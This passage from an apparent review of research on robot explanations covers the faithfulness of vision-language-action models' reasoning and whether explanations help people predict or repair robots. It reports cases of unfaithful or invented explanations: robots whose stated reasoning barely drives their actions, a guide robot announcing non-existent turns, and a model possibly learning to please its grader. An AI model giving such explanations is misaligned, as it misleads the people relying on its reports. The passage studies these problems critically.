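To find out whether the text affects the action, researchers have to interfere with it. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, adapted an idea from research on text models. Their robot arm reasons in fixed stages, which include the task, the plan, the next movement and the visible objects. The software stops it after stage *i*, makes it act at once, and computes its *action faithfulness*:

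AF(*i*) = ‖A(*i*) − A‖₁

Here A is the action after the full reasoning, A(*i*) is the action after the shortened reasoning, and the bars mean adding up the sizes of the differences between them. If the full reasoning leads to a movement of 3 centimetres forward and 1 to the left, and the shortened reasoning to 1 forward and 2 to the left, the score is 2 + 1 = 3. A high score means that the missing stages affected the action.

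The score was notably low when the software removed all the reasoning. Duan and colleagues think this is because they built their model from OpenVLA, which had been trained to act without reasoning. Removing all the reasoning is the most important test for a user because it removes the whole explanation. The higher scores for partial cuts are harder to interpret, since unfinished text may just disrupt a network trained on complete text.

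The main aim of the work was speed. The original system took about 5 seconds per step in simulation because it rewrote all its reasoning each time. The fastest new version, which reuses earlier text and acts without waiting for an update, took 0.7 seconds per step and completed 77.5% of tasks instead of 70.3%. However, its faithfulness scores were generally lower, meaning that its actions depended less on the reasoning it wrote.

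Action faithfulness also cannot show whether the robot responds to what the words mean. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that text written by a driving model called ORION affected its driving, but not through the text's meaning. ORION's stated intentions fitted its driving between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation, which was generally more consistent than for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it on an empty road. The distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order had practically the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the reduction.

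One way to isolate meaning is to compare each edit with a harmless rewording, as Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For each scene they calculate

effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

In four driving models, text edits such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" changed the path only slightly compared with blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, though, so a comparatively small effect could still matter on the road.

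Results for Alpamayo 1.5 conflict. It was among the four models with a weak connection, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that its reasoning had no measurable influence on its path. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead when the road was empty, the model travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. They tested it in a simulator that looks unlike its training data, which probably made the model rely less on its cameras, so they treat the size of this effect as an upper bound.

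*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found an effect. Their software predicts whether a line of reasoning will turn out correct and, if not, steers the model towards better wording. On 300 clips where Alpamayo 1.5 had strayed far from the recorded route, this cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 clips, the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

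The same software made a robot arm's reasoning more accurate without making the arm more successful. The arm ran on a model called DeepThinkVLA. When its own reasoning included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in the next few moments only 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise hardly moved. Some of these cases may be harmless, since the reasoning can mention a grasp while the arm is still approaching the object. But in a separate test, the arm succeeded in 86 of 100 attempts with its own reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no reasoning at all. These differences could be due to chance.

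*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger connection between reasoning and actions in the same model on tasks where the scene allowed several goals. When the instruction named the wrong object, the success rate fell, and supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of that loss.

These results suggest that a VLA uses its reasoning mainly when its other inputs do not determine the action. This would explain why the same model can seem faithful in one experiment and unfaithful in another. It also limits what we can learn by editing the reasoning text. If the camera image and the text both indicate braking, changing the text may have no effect because the image is sufficient by itself, even though the text might have contributed to the original decision. A large effect is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the robot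 follows its stated reasoning, which may be false.

### Training for faithful reasoning

Training can strengthen the connection between a robot's reasoning and its actions. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that reasoning learned only by imitation did not help when the effects of the robot's actions changed. Success fell by 32.0 percentage points, compared with 31.6 for a model without reasoning. DeepThinkVLA's developers therefore added reinforcement learning that rewards successful tasks. Karnik and colleagues tested the version with this extra training, and its gripper still did not follow the text reliably, so rewarding success was not enough.

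Foutter and colleagues directly reward a driving model for consistency. The model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then produces a path. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links: whether the description fits the image, whether each later step follows from the one before, and whether the path also fits the justification. Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

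The model was trained on American roads and tested on German ones. All five links held in 61.4% of its responses, compared with 43.4% when it was trained only for accurate paths, though its path error was about 4% larger. The researchers expected faithful reasoning to help in rare situations, so they used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. They report that their model responded appropriately, in both its reasoning and its path, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5.

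That gain is 7.6% compared with 4.6%, or about five scenes compared with three, too small a difference to establish much. The paths alone are somewhat better evidence, with appropriate responses in 31.8% of scenes compared with 15.4%. But Gemini also judged the responses, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that Gemini rates as appropriate.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A model could write a coherent justification but compute its path some other way. If the delivery robot always described wet floors correctly and then avoided them, it would pass all five checks even if it was reacting to glare.

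### Accurate and simplified accounts

Arnold and colleagues argue that robots working among people should give them accurate accounts. People act on what a robot tells them, and they respond differently to a robot that dropped an object by accident than to one that dropped it because it wrongly believed a user had told it to. An appeal to good intentions, such as "I'm just trying to help", is manipulative if nothing in the robot's design represents helping. Arnold and colleagues conclude that some systems may be unsuitable for highly social settings, at least without a human who can speak for them.

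A simplified explanation might be more useful to people than an exact one they can't use. People in a hospital corridor don't have time for an audit of a delivery robot's software, and Arnold and colleagues accept that the robot may only need to name its destination there. Sanneman and Shah found that complete information about a robot's objective increases people's workload, which is another reason not to tell users everything. For a neural network, the true cause may be a pattern across thousands of numbers that has no short description.

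Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish leaving out a cause from inventing one. If water caused the detour, "The front corridor is wet" is a fair simplification, although it omits the penalty *w*. If glare caused it, the same explanation is an invention, though it will still help the manager predict the robot's behavior as long as glare and water occur together. The manager's predictions will be wrong on the first bright, dry afternoon, or sooner if the manager dries the floor to stop the detours and it still shines.

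An explanation's accuracy matters most when conditions change or someone tries to fix the robot. A useful rule of thumb can still be honest if the robot presents it as a description of how it usually behaves, such as "I usually avoid wet floors", rather than as the reason for a particular decision.

The shop robot offers a compromise. It first gives a short answer, which Arnold and colleagues call "accurate, but imprecise", and the person can ask for more. The researchers did not test whether people would ask, and the robot can process only questions in specific forms. The approach also requires an accurate source for follow-up answers. The shop robot can consult its rules again, but a VLA can only generate more text, which may be no more faithful than its first answer.

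## Whether explanations help people predict the robot

An explanation can give the right cause and still leave people unable to predict what the robot will do next. Only an experiment with people can show whether an explanation improves their predictions, and many experiments are not designed to test this.

### What a prediction test needs

Suppose the delivery robot's penalty for a wet cell, *w*, is again 6. On map A it goes around the water, and on map B, where the dry route is longer, it goes through the water. An experimenter wants to know whether the sentence "I count a wet cell as six extra steps" helps people predict these routes.

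The test has to use situations that people have not seen. Someone who has watched the detour on map A can answer a question about map A from memory, so the test needs a question about map B to show whether they learned something that carries over. The situations should also be ones that people might get wrong, because nearly everyone will predict the shortest route on a dry floor, with or without an explanation.

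The experiment needs two control groups. People get many answers right by common sense alone, so one group neither sees the robot nor gets an explanation. The other watches the robot on map A but gets no explanation. Without this second group, the experimenter can't tell whether people learned from the explanation or from watching the robot drive around a puddle.

Studies should score people's predictions against what the robot does. If the robot reacts to glare but claims to avoid water, scoring predictions against its claim would hide that it misled people. Studies should also compare people's accuracy with that of always guessing the robot's most common choice. If the robot uses the front corridor nine days in ten, someone who always answers "front" will be right 90% of the time.

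### Forecasts from watching alone

People revise their predictions of what a robot will do a good deal without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people bet two dollars either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the trash or on a coin flip. Participants also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5, and the two answers were combined into a score from −5 (great confidence in the coin) to 5 (great confidence in the robot). They bet before and after a first video, which showed a success, one of five failures, or a failure followed by a success. They then saw two more successes.

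| What the arm did in the first video | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze above the bottle | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The evidence that these five failures differ in their effect is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for several tests). There is clearer evidence that forecasts recovered when the arm failed and then succeeded in the same video, since they did not differ significantly from forecasts after a plain success. By the end, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3.

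If an experiment explained the failure and then showed the robot succeeding, researchers could easily credit the explanation with this recovery. But the bets cannot show whether people's forecasts were accurate, because a person steered the arm in every video and the robot had no success rate of its own to estimate. Betting on success is also much coarser than predicting an action. Of the people who saw the thermos go into the trash, 42% counted it as a success, so they may not have noticed the error. An explanation such as "I mistook the thermos for the bottle" might be most useful in a case like this, where people got little warning from watching.

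Longer contact doesn't necessarily fix such misunderstandings. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked for up to five weeks with a robot that patrolled patients' rooms. Staff answered six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after it finds a closed door, and rated how sure they were. On topics where they had too little information, they felt they understood more as contact increased, but their answers did not improve. Every participant could press a button for more explanation of some alerts, so the study does not show what the explanations contributed.

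### Reasons for a single decision

*What Would I Do If...?*, by Love, Andriella and Alenyà, comes closest to a sound test on a physical robot. A robot in the entrance hall of a university building tried to start conversations with passers-by for 32 hours over four days. For each person, it multiplied its confidence that it had detected them correctly by a score for how engaged they seemed, based on their distance and gaze. It greeted the person with the highest result, or nobody in particular if no result was high enough.

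The robot's tablet showed each person who came up to it a picture of the robot's latest decision with one of three texts. The control group read only a description, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." A second group also read the reason, for example that Person A was looking at the robot. A third group read the reason and a counterfactual, which stated whom the robot would have approached if Person A had looked away. Everyone then imagined that a man called Bob was also in the hall, and picked what the robot would do if, for example, Bob looked away. Because the control group also saw the decision, the comparison isolates what the reason adds.

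A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. The 92 participants averaged 0.06 with the description, 0.23 with the reason, and 0.03 with both the reason and the counterfactual. Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved predictions and that adding the counterfactual significantly worsened them. They suggest that the extra sentence may have overloaded people or given them a false idea of the robot's intentions.

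The published averages do not support such firm conclusions. Each group had about 30 people, who answered one question each, and the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. A simple comparison of 0.23 with 0.06 gives a p-value of roughly 0.47, which is far from significant. The reported results come from logistic regressions, which would not normally differ so much from a simple comparison. The control group's average was above the −0.33 expected from guessing among the three possible decisions, so people could evidently work out something about the robot without hearing its reasons.

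The test was also easy because the question about Bob always concerned the factor named in the explanation. A person who had read about gaze, for example, answered a question about gaze and did not have to work out how the robot weighs gaze against distance.

In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that talks with several people at once. A neural network decides whether the robot should address one person or everyone, and what it should do, such as ask a question or respond to a remark. To explain these decisions, the researchers fitted decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the network. A language model then puts the path through the trees into words. In the "hierarchical" version, the network decides in stages, with a tree for each stage, while the "flat" version makes the whole decision at once.

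Twenty people took part in an online study with clips of the robot talking to two people. For the prediction questions, each clip stopped just before the robot spoke, and participants had to say whom it would address and what kind of remark it would make. For four clips, they read an explanation of the robot's next move with the answer blanked out. For four others, they had no explanation. Accuracy was about the same with hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and none. Yet when participants compared the two kinds side by side, they chose the hierarchical one 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times.

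Each person saw only two clips for each kind of explanation, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It also lacked a clean control, because participants had read full explanations of other clips in a separate rating task. Each blanked-out explanation was about the move that people had to predict, so even a clear improvement would have shown only that they could fill in the blank, not that they could apply what they had learned to another conversation.

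Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several moves were often plausible. The wording of the explanations may also have contributed. In one of their examples, the tree tests whether the amount of speech directed at one participant is above a threshold. The explanation describes this as "noticeably more attention", so a viewer can't tell from it how much is enough. It also includes the claim that addressing both people kept the attention shared between them, but the tree contains no such aim.

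### Success rates and likely failures

Users of general-purpose robots often want to know whether the robot can do a job. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what helps them judge this. A robot foundation model, such as a vision-language-action model, is a single network meant to carry out many tasks on request. The researchers recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the rest 16 tasks from published evaluations of real robot arms, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator.

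Before each task, participants saw a picture of the scene and some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, its success rate on a similar task, and a past failure from that similar task. They rated their confidence that the robot would succeed and then watched a video of the attempt. The researchers counted agreement that the robot would succeed as a prediction of success and any other answer as a prediction of failure.

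Only the estimated success rate significantly improved these predictions, and people who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have been right about two times in three, because the tasks had an average success rate of about 66% and the software picked a successful or failed video at random according to each task's own rate. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which treated "neutral" as a prediction of failure. The conditions were otherwise favourable, because the "estimates" were the results of real trials. A robot that had to estimate its success on an unfamiliar task would be less accurate.

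Most participants rated the descriptions of failures useful (63% for likely failures and 71% for past ones), but neither kind significantly improved their predictions. This may be a fault of the test, which scored only predictions of whether the robot would fail. A user warned that the robot may pick up the wrong bottle has a better idea of how it might fail, which the test didn't measure. A fairer test would have participants choose which of several possible failures is coming.

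The guide-robot experiment by Young and colleagues measured trust and satisfaction but not prediction, although many of the robot's explanations were forecasts. In both conditions where the robot described upcoming turns, including the best-rated one, it sometimes announced a turn that did not exist. At least one participant noticed a mismatch and was less satisfied. But the two blind or visually impaired participants praised how definite the robot sounded, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". The researchers could have stopped the robot before each junction and asked people which way it would go. False announcements would then have led to wrong answers, even though a confident tone can offset them in questionnaire ratings.

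### Evidence from text models

Researchers have run larger prediction tests on text-only language models. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more right answers out of 700. Since nobody answered twice without an explanation, even this small gain might come from reconsidering the question. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant to it. One participant read an explanation that compared mail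 carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded from it how the model would answer a question about police officers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found larger gains, but the predictors in their tests were five language models. They tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The predictor then has to say how the model will judge another patient, whose description differs in at most two features. The researchers measure the benefit as

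normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5%.

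Explanations helped on average, but in about 7% of cases with frontier models, and 15% with the smallest model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it wouldn't.

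Mayne and colleagues also included a control that the robot studies lack, replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced most of the benefit. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 31.7% with substitutes and 35.9% with the models' own explanations. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 points across model families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders cannot see. But the result also means that an outsider's plausible explanation is nearly as useful for prediction. A robot's explanation could therefore improve people's predictions without containing much information about how the robot works.

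### From text to physical robots

Language models are poor stand-ins for human users, which is the first obstacle to applying these results to robots. Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions, and explanations improved their accuracy by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average, compared with two points for people. On the questions people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The 11% to 37% gains may likewise overstate what a person would learn.

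In the text experiments, the predictor also reads the same text the model is given. A person next to a robot sees the corridor but doesn't know what the robot's camera picks up, so they may understand the robot's rule perfectly and still predict the wrong route.

A robot's behaviour is also harder to predict than a yes-or-no answer, because it unfolds over many movements and the robot can fail to carry out its own decision. An explanation might let someone foresee that the robot will try to pick up a cup, but not that the cup will slip. Even text models don't always give the same answer twice, and Mayne and colleagues calculated that this alone would limit the gain for one model to 77.8%, however good its explanations were. Slippery objects and changing light should lower the limit further for robots.

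A text model's explanation comes from the same network as its answer, but many robots' explanations come from a separate program that reads the logs or imitates the controller. Those explanations would not benefit from any advantage a model has in explaining itself. A vision-language-action model writes its own reasoning, but in several experiments its movements depended only weakly on that reasoning.

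However, users see a robot act many times and can check its explanations against what it does, so they might learn which explanations to believe. The hospital study suggests that repeated contact alone isn't enough for this if the robot gives little feedback.

### Where tests are missing

The table sets out the prediction tests for each kind of explanation. A dash marks something that none of these studies provides.

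| Explanation | What people predicted | Control without the explanation | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a request is impossible | — | — | — | — |
| Description of a likely or past failure (Sheidlower and colleagues) | Success at a new task | Yes | Videos of real arms | No significant gain |
| Narrative of past work | — | — | — | — |
| Reason for one decision (Love and colleagues) | Response to an imagined extra person | Yes, saw the decision only | Physical robot | Reported gain, doubtful |
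| Reason for one decision (Nigro and colleagues) | Next remark in a conversation | Yes, but after reading other explanations | Clips of a physical robot | No significant difference |
| Policy summary in words (Boggess and colleagues) | Actions of robot teams | — | Simulation | Better with newer summaries than with older ones |
| Selected examples (Lage and colleagues) | Actions in new states | — | Simulation | Better than guessing |
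| Objective, taught through examples (Huang and colleagues; Lee and colleagues) | Driving style or route | Random examples, in the driving study only | Simulation | Mixed |

The most convincing improvements come from simulations, where researchers mostly compared one explanation with another. These comparisons can show which summary is better, but not whether either is better than watching the robot for a few minutes. Studies with real robots more often have suitable controls, but they cover only single decisions and the chance of success. None tests a policy summary or a statement of the objective, the two kinds of explanation that should help most with new situations.

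No study has tested whether narratives help people predict the robot, although such a test would be simple to run. One group of office workers could watch recordings of the delivery robot's week, and a second group could watch the same recordings and also hear the robot's narrative. Both groups would then mark the route they expect the robot to take on floor plans with new patterns of wet cells. A third group could watch the recordings and hear "I count a wet cell as six extra steps", to compare narrating the robot's past with stating its objective.

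## Whether explanations help people correct the robot

A user whose robot has stopped usually wants to get it working again more than to predict what it will do. There are three ways to do that. If the delivery robot is waiting at a closed fire door, the office manager can open the door, which removes the obstacle this time. The manager can also change the instruction, such as by asking the robot to leave the parcel at reception, or change the robot's policy or objective so that it acts differently from now on.

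A lasting change takes the most understanding, because it also affects places the manager isn't thinking about. Suppose the penalty for a wet cell, *w*, is 6, and the manager lowers it to 3 to stop the detour on map A. The robot now goes through the single wet cell there. On another floor, the short route takes 4 steps and crosses three wet cells, while the dry route takes 14 steps. The short route's total drops from 22 to 13, which is less than the dry route's 14, so the robot starts driving through water it used to avoid.

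Most experiments have tested only whether explanations remove obstacles to correcting the robot. Many of them test only whether people can diagnose failures. In the study of RONAR's narrations, for example, people explained recorded failures but didn't repair anything.

### Choosing a remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, asked which details of a failure help people choose the right remedy. A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons: the object was too far away, too close to other objects, hidden, or missing, or the robot was lost or had faulty motors. Forty-five people watched twelve failures each. One group received no explanation, another read only which action had failed, such as that the robot could not move its arm to the object, and a third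 also read the cause, such as that the object was too far away.

People who read the cause of the failure chose the right remedy significantly more often than people who read an explanation without the cause or no explanation at all. Both kinds of explanation made people more confident that they knew which action had failed, but only naming the cause made choosing a remedy feel significantly easier than it did with no explanation.

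This study did not test people before they saw any explanations, so the groups may have differed from the start. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) added such a test. It combined the six causes with five objects to make 30 simulated failures. Participants first watched three successful runs and then six failures without explanations, one for each cause. They then saw twelve more failures, two for each cause, under one of five conditions: no explanation, the failed action alone, the failed action with its cause, the failed action with the last successful action, or all three details. The study measured how much each person's score improved between the two sets.

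Explanations that named the cause improved diagnosis compared with both no explanation (p = 0.001) and explanations that didn't name it (p = 0.014). They also improved people's choice of remedy compared with no explanation (p = 0.007), but here the researchers report no significant advantage over explanations that didn't name the cause.

The paper also recommends including the last successful action, but the evidence for this is weaker. Explanations that mentioned it helped people diagnose faults and choose remedies better than no explanation did, but the paper does not report that they were better than explanations that left it out. The full explanation, with all three details, was especially useful for internal faults, which people cannot see in the scene. For these faults, it improved both diagnosis (p = 0.002) and the choice of remedy (p = 0.044) compared with no explanation.

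The diagnosis scores partly measure reading, because someone who has just read that the object is hidden from view does not have to work out why the robot can't find it. The choice of remedy is a better test, although each cause in this simulation had exactly one remedy. Participants answered questions about animated pictures, so the results don't show whether they could have carried out the repair. The five groups had only 13 to 15 people each, after the researchers excluded ten people who made no mistakes in the first set and so were probably not novices.

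In both studies, the researchers also trained a neural network to write explanations from the robot's own data, such as its speed, its distance from the object and the status of each action. They counted an explanation as correct only if it matched the intended sentence word for word. The 2020 version reached 89.7% accuracy. It described a motor fault as normal driving about 20% of the time, which was its most worrying error because a user would then have no reason to help.

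The 2021 version was trained on simulations of a kitchen and averaged 81.8% in a simulated office that was not in its training data. It often confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others. A person wrongly told that an object was too far away might push it nearer to the robot but leave it just as crowded.

Das and colleagues then tested the generated explanations on 41 people, who saw the office failures with generated explanations, handwritten ones or none. The generated explanations clearly improved diagnosis compared with none (p < 0.001). Handwritten explanations led to significantly better choices of remedy than none (p = 0.038), but the improvement with generated ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). The researchers conclude that generated and handwritten explanations were equally effective, but with 12 to 15 people per group they could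 easily have missed a difference. They had also trained ten versions of the network and used the one that did best on the office simulations, so the results may overstate how well the network performs.

### Helping a robot in the same room

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people repaired failures in person. Each of 55 novices worked with a Baxter robot to put 16 household objects on a shelf in four rounds. The robot handled seven objects without trouble. It failed with the other nine because the object did not fit the gripper and could not be picked up, was too heavy to carry, or belonged in a spot on the shelf that the robot could not reach. The person then had to hand the object to the robot or put it on the shelf.

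The robot shook its head at every failure and spoke at one of three levels of detail. At the low level, it named the failed action and made a brief request, such as "Carry it for me." At the medium level, it added the cause. At the high level, it also mentioned the last successful action and made the request more specific.

| Failure in the first round | Low (11 people) | Medium (11 people) | High (33 people) |
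|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying: share who resolved it | 82% | 55% | 97% |
| Placing: share who resolved it | 18% | Not significantly different from the others | 61% |

The type of failure mattered as much as the level of explanation. More than 80% of people resolved the pick failures at every level of explanation, probably because it is easy to see that a gripper has failed to close on a box. With place failures, people could see that the robot needed help but not where the object should go. Khanna and colleagues think many put it on the upper shelf, although the robot had been trying to reach the lower one.

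With carry failures, people who heard the medium explanation did worst. They were significantly less successful than people who heard the high one, and slower than both other groups. The researchers suggest that hearing the cause of a failure can hinder people if it does not point to a remedy. But the low and medium groups differed in success by only three people, so the medium group's lower success may be due to chance.

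It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from explaining. When Baxter failed to place an object, the low-level request was "Place it for me", whereas the high-level one asked the person to use the part of the shelf that the robot could not reach, so people would know what to do even if they ignored the reason. The robots that built furniture improved people's help with specific requests alone, so Baxter's requests might have worked as well without the explanations. The study could have tested this by including a group that heard the specific request with no explanation.

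Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three levels (p = 0.29), although one level let three times as many people resolve a place failure. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have had little reason to prefer that level.

### Warning early, and in whose words

A robot can sometimes explain a problem before it fails, which gives people more time to help. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared early and late explanations in videos of a robot that fetches screws for gearbox kits. An experimenter emptied the screw bin, moved it, or put the finished kit's container out of reach. The robot ran on a behaviour tree, and its explanations used one of three sentence templates.

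| System | When the robot speaks | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | After the failure | "I could not complete my task." |
| Reactive | After the failure | I could not [subgoal] because I was not able to [failed action]. |
| Proactive | When an assumption stops being true | [What has changed], so I will not be able to [subgoal]. |

The proactive system needs extra checks in the behaviour tree to warn people early. The designers listed the assumptions behind each action, for example that the camera is sending new images, and the software monitors them while the robot works. If one stops being true, the robot can report it before attempting an action that will probably fail.

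The 186 participants rated the proactive robot as more intelligent and trustworthy than the reactive one, and its explanations as clearer and better timed. However, the proactive robot gave the reason for the failure, whereas the reactive one named only the action that had failed. The studies by Das and colleagues suggest that knowing the reason is useful whenever it comes, so the higher ratings may have little to do with the early warning. Participants also did not have to help the robot. A study in which people can act on the warning is still needed to test its practical advantage, that someone can refill the bin before the robot reaches it.

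Templates are reliable but can be awkward. Filling in the names of steps from the behaviour tree produced sentences such as "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." LeMasurier and colleagues planned to compare their templates with text from a language model. Some of the same researchers later designed a system that combines the two, described in *A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures Using Behavior Trees* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024).

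Das and colleagues made the closest existing comparison, between handwritten and generated explanations, but their network had learned to reproduce the handwritten sentences. Their study therefore tested whether software can pick the right explanation, but not whether people repair robots better when a language model chooses the words.

### Trust after an admitted failure

A robot that admits a failure may regain people's trust even if they learn nothing that helps them fix it. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In three of the puzzles, the robot was programmed to fail by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or not fully closing its gripper and carrying on as if it held a piece.

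The robot reacted to the failure in one of three ways. In the first, it ignored the failure. In the second, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. In the third, it named the mistake, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, fixed that itself.

After the missed grasps and misplaced pieces, people trusted the robot significantly more if it had admitted the failure, whether vaguely or specifically. The two kinds of admission did not differ significantly. When the robot froze, admitting it made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because people took the pause for normal processing.

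In the experiments on choosing a remedy, knowing the cause helped people decide what to do, though a designer who considered only trust might conclude that the robot need not name it. The tangram study did not measure how quickly or accurately people repaired the puzzle. It also cannot isolate the effect of naming the cause, because the robot that named its mistakes also fixed most of them.

The participants' comments suggest that even a vague admission can help people fix a failure. When the robot ignored its failure, one person felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not." Some people found the request for fixes clear and were glad to help, while others thought the robot was making them do its job. People can learn from an admission that it is their turn to act, which is useful when the remedy is obvious but would be less useful for a fault such as a worn gripper.

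A robot that detects its mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't, because its reports are more reliable. But in this study the researchers scripted the admissions, so the robot never missed a failure it was supposed to detect and never apologised for one that hadn't happened. Detectors on real robots make both kinds of error, so a robot that apologises for one failure may still miss the next.

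### Changing the instruction

There is much less evidence on whether explanations help people reword an instruction. The software that highlights conflicting sentences in an impossible specification is meant to help them do this, but its developers did not test whether users could repair a specification with it.

In *InterPReT*, instructions make lasting changes, because the software rebuilds the agent's policy whenever the user adds or removes one. In the study, 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a simulated racing car to drive. Half of them could only demonstrate with a game controller, and an ordinary neural network learned from their driving. The other half could also type instructions such as "slow down before turns", which a language model turned into a small program that determines which features affect the steering and speed. The demonstrations then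 set the strength of each effect. After each change, users could read a summary of the car's strategy and watch it drive.

Some users reused terms from the summary. One summary said that the car slowed down for sharp corners, which it marked as "border=1". The user then told the car to accelerate to top speed if the road was straight or the corner was not sharp, and added "border<0.4" in brackets. The language model put this threshold into the program. This let a person who could not program change one specific condition in the policy, which would have been hard to do by demonstration alone.

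The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the track where people had taught them. The group that could give instructions used 44% less demonstration data, and its cars were significantly faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers added random errors to the controls.

These results support the system as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the summary. *InterPReT* lists summaries among the components that contributed to the cars' performance, but no group gave instructions without seeing a summary. The additional tests removed the instructions or the structured program. The paper also doesn't report how many people reused terms from the summaries or whether doing so improved their cars.

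The summary is also limited as a guide to correction because the language model writes it while designing the program, before the demonstrations set the strengths. Users can learn from it that the car considers the sharpness of a corner, but not how strongly the trained car reacts to it. Instructions also cannot override the demonstrations. If a user types "go fast" but drives slowly, the software treats the slow driving as an example of what "fast" means. An office manager who guided the delivery robot through puddles while telling it to avoid water might have the same problem.

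### Correcting what the robot has learned

A robot can also help people correct its objective by telling them what it has not understood. *Robots That Know What to Ask* presents a method for robots that learn an objective from demonstrations. In its main example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a table. The person keeps the mug upright but pays little attention to a nearby laptop, so the mug passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or didn't think about it.

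The method models the probability of a demonstration as

P(demonstration) ∝ e^(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each feature *i* has a total φ over the movement, a weight θ in the person's objective, and a number β for how much attention the person paid to it. If β is zero for the laptop, its term is zero whatever θ is, so every weight fits the demonstration equally well. Standard methods use the same β for all features, so they would treat the person's inattention to the laptop as a sign that it doesn't matter.

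To find neglected features, the software measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, since people usually keep a feature fairly constant when they are paying attention to it. The software compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not count, and picks the set of neglected features that best fits the pattern. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When the software learns from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others, and it does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

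Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm, each giving new demonstrations under three conditions. The robot either asked for a demonstration without further guidance, first showed how it would currently move, or named the feature it was unsure of. The researchers had told everyone that the mug should stay upright, close to the table and away from people and electronics. They then measured how well the robot's movements would meet these four aims after it learned from each set of demonstrations.

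| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Average change in the reward (normalised) |
|---|---|
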